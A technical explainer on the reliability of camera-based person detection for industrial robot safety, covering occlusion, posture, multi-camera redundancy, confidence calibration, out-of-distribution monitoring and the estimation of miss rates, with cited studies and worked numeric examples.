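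Given one heavily hidden pedestrian and one visible one, the comparison picked out the hidden one 91% of the time, falling to 78% for lightly hidden pedestrians. The method needs no training on occlusion, but it needs a rectangle that spans the whole body, and it cannot flag anyone the detector has missed. It would also misjudge a crouching worker, because their short rectangle implies that they are far away while the depth network estimates that they are close. The system would then err on the side of caution and report an obstacle that isn't there.

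### Why people are harder to see beside a robot

An obstacle close to the camera hides a much wider strip further away. An object of width w at distance d from the camera hides a width of about w × D / d at distance D. A robot arm 15 centimetres thick, 1 metre from the camera, hides 60 centimetres at 4 metres, which is more than the width of most people's shoulders. As the arm moves, the hidden strip sweeps across the floor.

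The objects that workers carry or work on can also hide them from view. Someone delivering a box to a palletising cell holds it in front of their chest, and at an assembly station the workpiece hides the legs of whoever leans over it. The arm, the workpiece or the load is most likely to block the view of a person who is within reach of the arm.

An average test set gives too little weight to moments when a person is largely hidden. The detector in Onyenweaku and colleagues' tests missed 3% of visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones, counted per appearance in single road images. If 5% of the people in a test set are largely hidden and the rest are visible, it misses 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 27%, or 4.2%. If 40% of the people within reach of a robot are largely hidden, it misses 12.6% of them. The 5% and 40% shares are invented, but they show that the miss rate can triple without any change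 in the detector or the light.

Training on artificially masked images is a common remedy for occlusion. Onyenweaku and colleagues found that it raised average precision by about 4 points out of 100 on the hardest images in KITTI, a set of German road scenes, but brought no gain on CityPersons, another set of street images.

### Which hidden parts matter most

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these tests, ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities, with labels showing which of 17 points on the body were hidden. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians per frame on average. The miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 points for eyes, ears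 and nose.

Overall miss rates and the effect of a hidden ankle varied widely between detectors. Cascade R-CNN, in a version built for pedestrians, missed 5.6% overall, and a hidden left ankle added about 6 points. The large version of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector released in 2025, missed 18.9%, and a hidden left ankle added 33 points. At a threshold of 0.75, its overall miss rate rose to 51.3%. Further training of the small YOLOv12 on pedestrian images cut the difference a hidden left ankle made from 33 points to 21, but with the threshold unchanged, the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%.

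An older experiment suggests the opposite. Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, pasted a cardboard box over the upper half of pedestrians in KITTI images, or a brick wall over the lower half. They counted a detection as lost if it vanished or its confidence score fell by more than 0.5. A small YOLO network lost 8.3% of its detections with the box and only 1.0% with the wall.

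Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study defined a hidden part. In the labels Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, an eye counts as hidden when the person is facing away, even if the head is in full view, so their figure for the head understates how much covering it would reduce detection. Hidden ankles often go with hidden knees and hips, so a label for one hidden joint can mean that half the body is hidden. Henriksson and colleagues changed only the obstacle, which makes cause and effect clearer, but they had only 314 images with pedestrians and their obstacles were artificial. A plant has reason to test with each half of the body covered in turn.

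Occlusion can also combine with other changes. Henriksson and colleagues had not trained their network on grey images, and when they removed the colour, it lost 14.3% of its detections. With the box added as well, it lost 26.8%, more than the sum of the two separate losses.

### Recognising what a worker is about to do

Some robots have to predict what a person will do as well as detect that the person is there. *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a system that predicts which gear or shaft a worker is about to pick up, so that a robot arm can fetch it. A depth camera supplies the positions of the parts, the direction of the worker's gaze and the movement of the body's joints, and a sensor worn on one hand supplies that hand's motion. The system computes a confidence value for each of these four inputs and gives less weight to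 those with low values when it combines them.

Five people took part, with ten trials for each component. The researchers trained the model on unobstructed recordings and then tested it under five conditions:

| Condition | Intentions recognised correctly |
|---|---|
| Unobstructed | 87.86% |
| Low light (darkened images) | 83.58% |
| Face hidden | 77.14% |
| Upper body hidden | 43.17% |
| Whole body hidden | 30.00% |

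An accuracy of 30% means that the system named the wrong part in 70% of cases, which would make the robot fetch the wrong gear. These figures don't measure how often a detector would have missed the person altogether.

The results show a weakness in combining sensors. The sensor on the worker's hand still works when the body is hidden from the camera, and in a separate, unobstructed test that sensor alone was right 72.93% of the time. The combined system did far worse once the camera lost sight of the body, although it was designed to discount unreliable inputs. One likely reason is that its training included no examples of hidden bodies. The paper also acknowledges that its method of balancing the inputs works only during training and cannot respond quickly when one of them suddenly fails.

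### People who are visible but unfamiliar

A detector can miss someone in plain view if few people in its training images looked similar. Standing people are about three times as tall as they are wide. A crouching worker's outline is closer to a square, with the knees in front of the chest and the legs folded out of sight. When a person lies down, the long vertical edges of their legs can become horizontal, and a network whose filters respond to vertical edges may miss them unless training has also produced filters for horizontal ones. If engineers reduce false alarms by discarding detection rectangles that are wider than they are tall, they also discard people lying on the floor.

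In the street data, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that the detectors missed people with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people in mid-stride. The detectors also missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the camera, and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. Someone working at a machine often stands still with both feet together, side-on to a camera on the wall.

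Straight arms were three times as common in the data as bent ones, yet the detectors missed people with straight arms 4.9 percentage points more often, so rarity doesn't explain all of the differences. Perhaps a bent elbow makes a body's outline more distinctive. Pedestrians with bent elbows are often carrying something, so small loads may not hurt detection, unlike a carton that covers the chest. These figures don't cover people crouching inside a robot cell, where posture could have a much larger effect.

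Protective clothing hides other cues. A hooded suit with a mask covers the hair, skin and neck, and a loose suit blurs the outline of the waist and legs. A network can also learn to rely on familiar workwear, as it can on lighting. If everyone in its training images wears a yellow vest, a visitor in a dark coat may get a lower score.

Clothing, surroundings and camera often change together. When Onyenweaku and colleagues tested a KITTI-trained detector on 350 street images from Lagos, its average precision fell from 0.88 to 0.45. The same kind of detector trained on CityPersons reached 0.74 on the same images. This shows that the choice of training images can matter more than many changes to the model. The result can't be attributed to how people look, because the two training sets differ in size, crowding, geography and much else.

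Motion detection doesn't depend on a person's appearance, because anyone who moves changes the image, whatever they are wearing. For this reason, Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a German research project on robot cells, adds conventional motion detection to its learned person detector. But someone who has collapsed or is kneeling over a sensor may not move enough to trigger it.

### Looking for parts of the body

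If an obstacle hides half a person, a detector trained on the other half may still find them. Henriksson and colleagues trained three copies of the same network, one on whole pedestrians, one on their upper halves and one on their lower halves. The table gives the average precision of each, where 1 is perfect.

| Network | No obstacle | Box over upper half | Wall over lower half |
|---|---|---|---|
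| Whole body | 0.874 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| Upper half | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.823 |
| Lower half | 0.845 | 0.787 | 0.638 |

With the box in place, the lower-half network gave a higher confidence score than the whole-body network in 60% of the images. Its precision still fell, although the box lay outside the region it was trained to mark, so it must have been using some of the image around that region.

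To save computing time, Henriksson and colleagues suggest running the half-body networks only when the whole-body network gives a low score. This would fail in the worst case, when the whole-body network misses a person entirely, because it then draws no rectangle and gives no score to trigger the others. Running all three networks at once avoids this problem but takes more computing time and adds false alarms, since overalls on a hook can be mistaken for half a person. Fraunhofer IKS has built a monitor of this type, which checks for body parts alongside the whole person.

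Body parts also matter because robots may touch people in some applications, and the permitted force depends on where the contact is. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured the collision forces of a robot arm that tightens screws on an engine block. From these they set speed limits of 50 millimetres a second near the head and 200 near the thighs. They then compared four ways of locating a worker with one depth camera, using markers on the worker's body as a reference. They counted a sample as a failure if it had no prediction or an impossible distance.

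| Method | Longest delay | Distance walked in that time | Failures while lifting a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle around the body | 370 ms | 59 cm | 7% |
| Outline of the body | 559 ms | 89 cm | 0% |
| Joint positions (pose estimation) | 305 ms | 49 cm | 0–11%, depending on the body part |
| Outline of each body part | 812 ms | 130 cm | 0–3%, depending on the body part |

Outlines were more reliable than rectangles when the worker lifted a box, but the method that outlines each body part was so slow that someone could walk 1.3 metres before the robot reacted. The delays include the time the robot needed to slow down. Faster processors will shorten them, and the four models date from 2014 to 2018.

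The most reliable method varied with posture. Pose estimation lost the right upper arm in 31% of samples when the worker stood 2.5 metres from the camera, while the body-part outlines never lost it there. When he sat with his arms stretched out at 5.5 metres, the body-part outlines lost the left lower arm in 41% of samples and pose estimation lost it in 5%. These results come from one person, so they aren't failure rates for a workforce. Bricher and Müller describe the system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety device.

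When a robot's speed limit depends on which body parts it detects, a hidden part can lead it to move dangerously fast. If a carried box hides a worker's head and the system finds only the thighs, it may allow four times the speed permitted near the head. The best-performing robot in the earlier *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) also depended on finding the head, because it slowed when any body part came close but stopped only when the head did. To be safe, either rule must assume that a head the system can't find is in the worst possible place.

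### Remembering people who disappear

Tracking links detections from one frame to the next and predicts where a person will be if the detector loses them. It works well for short gaps, such as the half second in which a robot arm passes in front of someone, but the prediction becomes less reliable as the gap grows. Three seconds after a worker has walked behind a machine, they could be anywhere in the hidden space within 4.8 metres of where they were last detected. A tracker that drops undetected people after two seconds will report an empty cell while someone kneels behind the machine for ten minutes.

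As with a smear on the lens, waiting for more frames helps little, because the same crate hides the person in each one. If a detector missed a largely hidden person in 27% of frames, treating the frames as independent would put the chance of ten misses in a row at about two in a million, which understates the risk.

Tracking also needs a first detection. After a restart, the tracker has no record of anyone already inside the cell, such as a contractor, until the classifier detects them.

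### Adding a second camera

A camera on the other side of the cell can see a worker whom a crate hides from the first camera. In *Real time enhancement of operator's ergonomics in physical human-robot collaboration scenarios*, for example, Arvanitis, Piperigkos and colleagues (2023) used several stereo cameras to follow an operator's posture beside a robot. A second camera improves safety less if it misses the same people as the first.

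Suppose each of two cameras misses 10% of people per encounter, and the robot stops if either one detects somebody. The probability that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

Suppose two cameras each miss 10% of people. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If the same carried box or crouching posture always makes both cameras miss the same people, together they miss 10%, no better than one camera alone.

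Real pairs of cameras will usually fall in between. If 5% of encounters involve something that makes both cameras miss the person, each camera must miss about 5.3% of the other encounters to reach its total of 10%. If those remaining misses are independent, the cameras jointly miss 5% + 0.95 × 5.3% × 5.3%, or about 5.3% of all encounters. That is more than five times the 1% an engineer would get by multiplying 10% by 10%, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third camera with the same weakness could not bring the joint miss rate below 5%.

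The position of the cameras affects whether they miss a worker for the same reason. A pallet stack that hides a worker from one camera will also hide them from another on the same wall, but often not from one on the opposite wall. A ceiling camera can see over the stack, but it captures heads and shoulders from above, and such views may be rare in the detector's training images. Different positions do little about posture and clothing if both cameras use the same detector. A suit unlike those in the training images is unfamiliar from every side, and a second detector trained on the same images may also fail to recognize the person wearing it. A sensor that works differently, such as a laser scanner that registers any object, is less likely to miss the person for the same reason.

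Each camera also produces false alarms. If either camera can stop the robot, and each does so needlessly on 5% of vehicle arrivals, the robot stops needlessly on between 5% and 10% of arrivals. Requiring both cameras to agree would reduce these stops, but the robot would then keep running if either camera missed a person.

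## Can the classifier tell that conditions have changed?

Engineers could set a robot to slow down when its detector becomes unreliable, if they could tell this from the detector's output. The obvious signal to use is the confidence score. For this to work, the scores have to be calibrated, which means that outputs scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and they have to stay calibrated in dim light, falling as much as accuracy does.

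Suppose that in normal light a detector gives 1,000 outputs a score of 0.9, and 900 of them are right. In dim light it gives another 1,000 outputs the same score, but only 700 are right. Anyone relying on the score expects 100 errors and gets 300. Engineers summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the outputs into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the gaps:

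ECE = sum over all bins of (n / N) × |share right − average score|

Here n is the number of outputs in a bin and N is the total across all bins. The example has only one bin, so its ECE is 0 in normal light and 0.2 in dim light.

Recalibrating on normal images does not correct overconfident scores in dim light. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before turning them into scores. With two categories, a score of 0.9 comes from a raw output of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20, and a score of 0.7 comes from 0.85. If only 70% of the outputs scored 0.9 in dim light are right, a T of 2.6 (2.20 / 0.85) would correct their scores. But in normal light 90% of such outputs are right, so an engineer who has only normal images would leave T at 1. Setting T to 2.6 would make the scores in normal light too low, at 0.7.

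A model is calibrated only for a particular mix of conditions, and combining normal and dim images hides the errors in each. Of all 2,000 outputs, 1,600 are right, so a T that turns every score into 0.8 gives an ECE of 0 on the mixture, even though the scores are 0.1 too low in normal light and 0.1 too high in dim light.

### How much calibration suffers

The best-known measurements come from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They distorted the test images of two standard collections in 16 ways, including blur, at five intensities each. For ImageNet, the larger collection, the results were:

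| Method | Median ECE | ECE exceeded in the worst quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling on normal images | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.032 | 0.053 |

An ensemble is several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting values. Their outputs tend to match on familiar images and differ on unfamiliar ones, so averaging them lowers the score for unfamiliar images. Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit from five copies and none from a single larger network. Five copies take about five times as much computing as one.

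Newer methods have not clearly improved on this. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers 420 models trained on eight tasks with real changes, such as a different medical scanner or a new location. None of the tasks involved a factory. Methods designed for calibration under shift did not consistently beat temperature scaling when the calibration set used for temperature scaling included some unrelated images, in this case pictures of textures. Networks trained from scratch were less well calibrated than those that started from large general-purpose models, and ensembles of the latter did best. But better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration in normal conditions, as with the T of 2.6.

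A plant could instead recalibrate on deliberately damaged copies of its own images. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) found that this reduced calibration error under several kinds of shift. The method works only to the extent that the damage resembles the changes that occur in use, a limit that Roschewitz and colleagues point out for a similar method.

These studies tested classifiers, but detectors seem harder to calibrate. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) found detectors poorly calibrated even on familiar kinds of image, and calibration methods made for classifiers worked less well on them. According to the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), calibration error under shift can vary with the object's category, its size and the region of the image. The error can also grow after engineers successfully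 adapt the detector's internal features to the new setting. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found larger calibration errors near the edges of the image, where someone walking into view first appears.

### A missed person has no score

Even perfect calibration does not account for the most dangerous errors, which are missed people. *Cal-DETR* (2023) explains that a detector is calibrated when its confidence matches its precision. Suppose 100 workers cross a dim aisle and the detector draws 60 rectangles, all scored 0.9, of which 54 contain a worker. The calibration error is zero, but the detector has missed 46 workers and produced no scores for them that could warn of the error.

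A detector's scores can even be higher when it makes errors. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested monitors meant to recognise when a car's detector had missed a road user or placed one more than 3 metres off. The detector worked on scans from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The paper reports each monitor's AUROC, the probability that a frame with such an error gets a higher alarm score than a frame without one. Random guessing would give 0.5. A monitor that raised the alarm when the detector's highest score was low reached only 0.436, probably because these errors happen more often in crowded scenes, where at least one object is usually easy to detect and gets a high score.

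TRIM computes simple statistics, such as the average and the maximum, for each channel of the detector's intermediate values. It feeds the statistics from several successive frames to a small network trained on labelled examples to recognise patterns that accompany a miss. It reached an AUROC of 0.704. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also had to flag 75.9% of the frames without one. Since about 15% of the test frames contained a miss, it would flag 79% of all frames, and fewer than one in five flagged frames would contain a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues offer it as an additional signal, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

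A monitor can catch more missed people by looking for body parts. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) describes the body-part monitor from Fraunhofer IKS, which reports a probable miss when it finds an arm or a head that belongs to no detected person. The paper compares it with a monitor that uses a second detector for whole people, on 11,691 everyday photographs. Depending on the type of detector, the second person detector flagged 3 to 20% of the images in which the main detector had missed someone. A separate detector for body parts flagged 40 to 44% of them and raised false alarms on only 3 to 6% of the other images.

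The low figures for the second person detector are a measured example of two detectors sharing a weakness, since both had learned from the same images of whole people. The body-part monitor still failed to flag more than half of the images in which the main detector missed a person. It also needs a visible body part, so darkness or steam can cause both it and the main detector to fail. Misses in a robot cell may also differ from those in photographs. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traced misses to five mechanisms, each the failure of one component of the detector, and found that the proportions of misses they caused differed significantly between standard benchmarks and robots' own images.

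### How an out-of-distribution monitor works

Another approach ignores the detector's answers and asks whether the image resembles the training data. An out-of-distribution monitor does this in three steps:

1. For each frame, it computes a number that should be high when the image is unfamiliar.
2. Before the system goes into use, engineers compute this number for a calibration set of normal frames and choose a threshold. If they have 10,000 frames and accept false alarms on 5% of them, they set the threshold so that 500 frames lie above it.
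3. When a new frame exceeds the threshold, the system acts. It may slow the robot, call a technician or rely on a sensor that does not use the classifier.

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* reports that changing the camera's settings can improve accuracy significantly, so a system might also try another exposure before it stops the line.

Monitors differ mainly in how they compute the number used to flag unfamiliar images. Those that need the least computation use the network's output, for example by treating a low top score as a sign of an unfamiliar image. With two categories, raw outputs of 2 and 0 give a top score of 0.88, and so do raw outputs of 12 and 10. Only the difference counts, so the score does not show whether an unfamiliar image has made all the raw outputs unusually small or large. Ovadia and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested gave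 confident answers when a network trained on handwritten digits received images from a different collection.

Feature-distance monitors use the network's intermediate values, which place each image at a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Training images of the same category form a cluster in this space. Fraunhofer IKS's *out of distribution detection* explains that a monitor can measure how far a new image lies from the centre of all the clusters or, for more precision, from the nearest cluster. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how widely each cluster normally spreads. Suppose one feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. If a new image has values of 14 and 60, the first is four standard deviations from its average and the second is only half of one. The 14 is therefore the warning sign, even though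 the 60 is further from its average.

Gradient-based monitors calculate how much the network's constants would have to change to move its output towards some target, such as equal scores for every category. In a common version, familiar images produce a larger change than unfamiliar ones. The calculation runs backwards through part or all of the network, which adds time to every frame. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scoring methods on small benchmark images, using networks trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer. The results suggest that how well a monitor works depends heavily on the features the network has learned, so the best monitor for one detector may not be the best for another.

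Prototype-based monitors compare parts of an image with stored examples of known things. *Finding Dino* (Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2024) presents PROWL, which needs no training on the site's own images. A user lists the expected categories, for example person, pallet and vehicle, and supplies 5 to 20 outlined examples of each. The general-purpose network DINOv2 turns every example into a list of features. PROWL compares the features at each point in a new image with all the stored examples and marks the point as unknown if even the best match is poor. Another program outlines whole objects, and PROWL reports an object as unknown if most of its points are.

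PROWL performs much better with the outlines. In a set of road scenes with strange objects, PROWL without outlines caught 95% of the points on those objects but wrongly flagged 26.6% of the others. With outlines, it wrongly flagged only 1.75%. In railway images, PROWL without outlines also flagged plants and buildings because they weren't on the list of known categories, and its F1 score was 14 out of 100. With outlines, the score was 90. In a factory, someone might leave hoses, racks and cables off such a list.

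Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* offers PROWL to industry and states that it greatly reduces false alarms, but gives no figures from a plant. The published tests used road, rail and sea scenes. The idea still suits a robot cell, because if a visitor in a protective suit looks unlike any known person, PROWL may report an unknown object, and the robot can stop for that just as it does for people.

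### New objects and familiar objects seen badly

A dimly lit worker is an example of covariate shift, a different problem from an unfamiliar object. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) treats a change in lighting as a minor covariate shift and a sketch in place of a photograph as a larger one. Lighting changes matter most in a robot cell because lamps fail more often than unfamiliar objects appear.

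A monitor that detects new kinds of object may not detect a change in conditions. Leading monitors that focus on new kinds of object faltered on the photographs in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, which vary only the lighting and the camera settings. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), an ordinary classifier detected slight motion blur with an AUROC of 0.59, not much better than chance (0.5), and the strongest blur with an AUROC of 0.73.

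PROWL may miss changes in lighting because it rescales the similarities within each image to run from 0 to 1. If dim light lowered every similarity by the same amount, the rescaled values would not change. Real dimming is less even, so only a test could show how well PROWL would detect it. Its results on strange objects are not evidence that it would detect a failed lamp.

A monitor may flag a small change in the light that doesn't affect the detector. It can also fail to flag a dangerous one, because the detector can start to miss people before the image looks unusual overall, for instance when a shadow covers only the aisle where they walk. An engineer therefore needs to check the monitor against the detector's misses as well as against changes in the image.

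### What the alarms cost

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1% of frames come from shifted conditions, and that the monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of normal frames. Out of 10,000 frames:

| | Frames | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 100 | 90 |
| Normal | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

The monitor flags 5.9% of all frames, and only 90 of its 585 alarms (about 15%) are real. At 30 frames a second, it raises almost two alarms a second on average, too many for a plant to stop its robot each time.

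Waiting for several flagged frames in a row would remove isolated false alarms but not lasting ones, such as those from a reflection. Raising the threshold helps more. If only 0.1% of normal frames exceeded it, there would be about 10 false alarms. If the monitor still caught 90 shifted frames, 90% of its alarms would be real, but it would catch fewer because some would also fall below the higher threshold.

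The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common the shift is. Suppose 20% of 10,000 frames came from shifted conditions. The same monitor, which flags 90% of shifted frames and 5% of normal ones, would flag 1,800 shifted frames and 400 normal ones, so 82% of its alarms would be real. An operator who learned to ignore the alarms over the summer, when most were false, could keep ignoring them in a dark winter, when shifts are more common and most alarms are real.

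### Slow drift and tests on batches

Some changes are too gradual for any single frame to look odd. If a hall's lamps lose 2% of their light each month, they will have lost 38% after two years. Comparing each month's images with the previous month's would show only a 2% drop each time, so the comparison has to use a fixed reference, such as the images from the original test.

Batch tests compare many recent images with such a reference. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). An engineer divides some quantity, such as brightness, into bins and calculates

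PSI = sum over all bins of (q − r) × ln(q / r)

where q is the share of reference images in a bin and r is the share of recent ones. Suppose the reference has 10% dark, 60% medium and 30% bright frames, and this month's figures are 20%, 60% and 20%. The dark bin contributes 0.069, the medium bin nothing and the bright bin 0.041, so the PSI is 0.11. If the engineer had merged dark and medium into one bin, the same data would have given 0.05.

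Khademi, Hopka and Upadhyay (2023), in *Model Monitoring and Robustness of In-Use Machine Learning Models*, applied the index to the pixel values of about 22,000 images of traffic in San Diego. They compared each image with a copy to which they had added artificial noise. The index usually rose with the amount of noise, by day and by night, and even a little noise of one type pushed it above 1. Comparing an image with its own noisy copy is easier than comparing factory images from two different months. Khademi and colleagues know of no established threshold for an alarm, and note that the index ignores where in the image a change occurs. If a shadow moves from the floor onto a worker, the pixel values may hardly change overall, and the index would stay low.

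The test closest to a factory robot's situation comes from a press shop that makes car parts. In *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection on Image Data in Manufacturing* (2023), Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues at Audi and the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering used 6,131 photographs of good and faulty parts from three types of camera, and a classifier that sorted them with an F1 score of up to 98%. They damaged the test images in six ways that imitate camera and lighting faults. They then reduced each image to a short list of features, or to the classifier's output, and used statistical tests to decide whether the damaged batch could have come from the same distribution as the training images.

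With full batches, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected all six faults. Another test missed overexposure when it used the classifier's output scores. Jin and colleagues then varied the batch size, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the output scores. It detected the two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise with 200 images. The lighting faults were the hardest to detect, with underexposure requiring 500 images and overexposure 600. The figure of 600 is probably imprecise. For overexposure, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed) fell from 0.55 with 500 images to 0.02 with 600, which suggests that the result depended heavily on which images were chosen.

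The tests also flagged batches that came from a new type of camera or contained only faulty parts. Plant operators may want to know about both, but neither means that the classifier has become less accurate. Jin and colleagues leave distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones to later work. The study used images of parts, not people, and did not test prototype-based or gradient-based monitors.

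A batch test is also slow. A camera at 30 frames a second delivers 600 images in 20 seconds, but most of them are near copies of each other. Taking one image a minute gives more variety, but collecting 600 then takes ten hours. Running the test every 20 seconds would also raise 216 false alarms a day, because a test at the usual 5% level flags one unchanged batch in 20. Batch tests are therefore useful for finding an ageing lamp or a camera that has lost its focus, but they cannot protect a person who walks into the cell before the result is available.

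### The threshold depends on a distribution too

A monitor is supposed to warn when the distribution changes, but its threshold is set using a calibration set that reflects someone's estimate of normal conditions. Suppose 80% of the calibration frames are bright and 20% are dim but within the permitted range. At the chosen threshold, the monitor flags 2% of the bright frames and 17% of the dim ones, or 5% overall. In winter, 60% of the frames are dim, and the false alarm rate rises to 11%, even though the rate for each kind of frame is unchanged. If an engineer then raises the threshold to get back to 5%, the monitor also misses more of the truly unusual frames.

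If a lamp was already failing when engineers recorded the calibration set, the monitor will treat its dim light as normal, and no alarm will alert them to the mistake. The best threshold can also vary from place to place. For PROWL it was 0.55, 0.60 or 0.70, depending on which of three sets of road scenes Sinhamahapatra and colleagues used. Engineers also can't be sure what share of shifted frames a monitor will catch, because they can measure it only on the kinds of shift they thought to include.

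An imperfect monitor can still reduce the danger. Suppose a robot encounters people 10,000 times, 100 of them in shifted conditions. If its detector misses 20% of people in those conditions and 0.1% otherwise, it misses about 30 people, 20 of them in shifted conditions. Suppose a monitor recognizes the shift in 90 of those 100 encounters and slows the robot enough to prevent harm. If the monitor's failures are independent of the detector's, about 2 of the 20 misses remain dangerous, and the total number of dangerous misses drops from about 30 to 12.

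The monitor and the detector may well fail together, since a monitor that uses the detector's own features can miss the same things. In the worst case, the detector misses the person in all ten encounters that the monitor overlooks, and the total drops only to 20. That is still a third fewer, provided that nobody has switched the monitor off because of its false alarms. Both totals depend on the share of encounters in shifted conditions (1%) and the miss rate there (20%), which the plant has to estimate before it can say how much the monitor helps.

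## How is the probability of missing a person estimated, and what does the estimate assume?

An overall miss rate depends on how often each working condition occurs and on the share of people the detector misses in that condition. The operational profile, the estimate of how often each permitted condition occurs, supplies the frequencies, which add up to 100%. An engineer multiplies each frequency f by the miss rate m for that condition and adds up the results:

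overall miss rate = f₁ × m₁ + f₂ × m₂ + f₃ × m₃ + …

The table does this for a packing cell with three kinds of light. The numbers are invented, and the miss rates are per encounter.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| Dim light | 4% | 2% | 0.080% |
| Glare | 1% | 20% | 0.200% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.375% |

The system misses about one person in 267. If glare actually affects 3% of encounters and normal light 93%, the contributions become 0.093%, 0.080% and 0.600%. The overall miss rate then more than doubles to 0.773%, although the classifier has not changed.

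Errors in the profile affect the estimate most when they involve conditions in which the detector performs badly. Moving two percentage points of encounters from normal to dim light would add 0.038 percentage points to the total probability of a miss, while moving them to glare would add 0.398. Such conditions may also be rare, which makes their frequency hard to estimate. If glare affects 3% of encounters, an engineer who observes 200 encounters has a 6% chance of seeing glare at most twice.

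The profile also has to be based on each condition's share of encounters, not its share of hours. Low sun might shine into the camera for 15 minutes a day, or about 1% of the time. If the day shift goes home during those minutes, 3% of the day's encounters could happen then.

### Combinations of conditions

If an engineer describes the workplace by six factors (light, steam, occlusion, posture, clothing and distance from the camera), with five levels of each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate in one combination is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, because a detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1% would have a 5% chance of getting through that many. Testing every combination this way would take about 47 million encounters.

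Testers can cover every pair of conditions, such as dim light with a crouching worker, in as few as 25 well-chosen combinations. These tests would expose many weaknesses, but they would not give a miss rate for each combination, and a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide could go undetected.

Another shortcut is to test the most common situations first. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) suggests stopping when the tested situations make up, say, 99% of use, and assuming either the worst or an average result for the rest. If the packing cell's engineers assumed the detector missed everyone in the untested 1%, this would add one percentage point to the miss rate, nearly three times the original 0.375%. Assuming an average result is risky because rare combinations are probably harder than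 common ones.

How often conditions occur together must also be counted separately. If 4% of encounters happen in dim light and 5% in steam, and the two are independent, 0.2% happen in both. But if the night shift does the steam cleaning with half the lamps off, the true share could be as high as 4%.

### Dividing the input space into cells

A list of named conditions leaves out whatever the engineer did not think of. Zhao and colleagues instead divide up the input space, the set of all inputs that the classifier could receive. Their formula has the same form as the sum above:

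λ = Op₁ × λ₁ + Op₂ × λ₂ + Op₃ × λ₃ + …

Here λ is the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong, Opᵢ is the probability that this input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. They demonstrated the method on a set of points in a square, each with one of two labels, in four steps:

1. They found the smallest distance between two points with different labels, 0.004013, and divided the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. They assumed that all points in a cell this small share one correct label.
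2. They estimated how often inputs fall in each cell by kernel density estimation, which replaces every observed point with a small hill and adds the hills together.
3. They drew random points in each cell and counted how many the classifier got wrong.
4. They multiplied the two estimates for each cell and added up the products.

The error rate was 0.298% with all cells weighted equally and 0.489% with cells weighted by frequency. The frequency-weighted rate was higher because errors tended to occur along the border between the two labels, where points were also common.

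The method also gives a confidence level. Every frequency and every error rate is an estimate, and the uncertainty in each cell's product is

variance of Op × λ = E(λ)² × V(Op) + E(Op)² × V(λ) + V(Op) × V(λ)

where E is the estimate and V its variance. This can be applied to glare in the packing cell. Suppose the 1% frequency has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the 20% miss rate comes from only 50 encounters, its standard deviation is 5.7 points. The three terms are then 0.00000100, 0.00000032 and 0.00000008, so most of the uncertainty comes from the frequency. Glare's contribution of 0.2% has a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If all the other figures were exact, the engineer could state with 97.5% confidence that the overall miss rate is below 0.61%.

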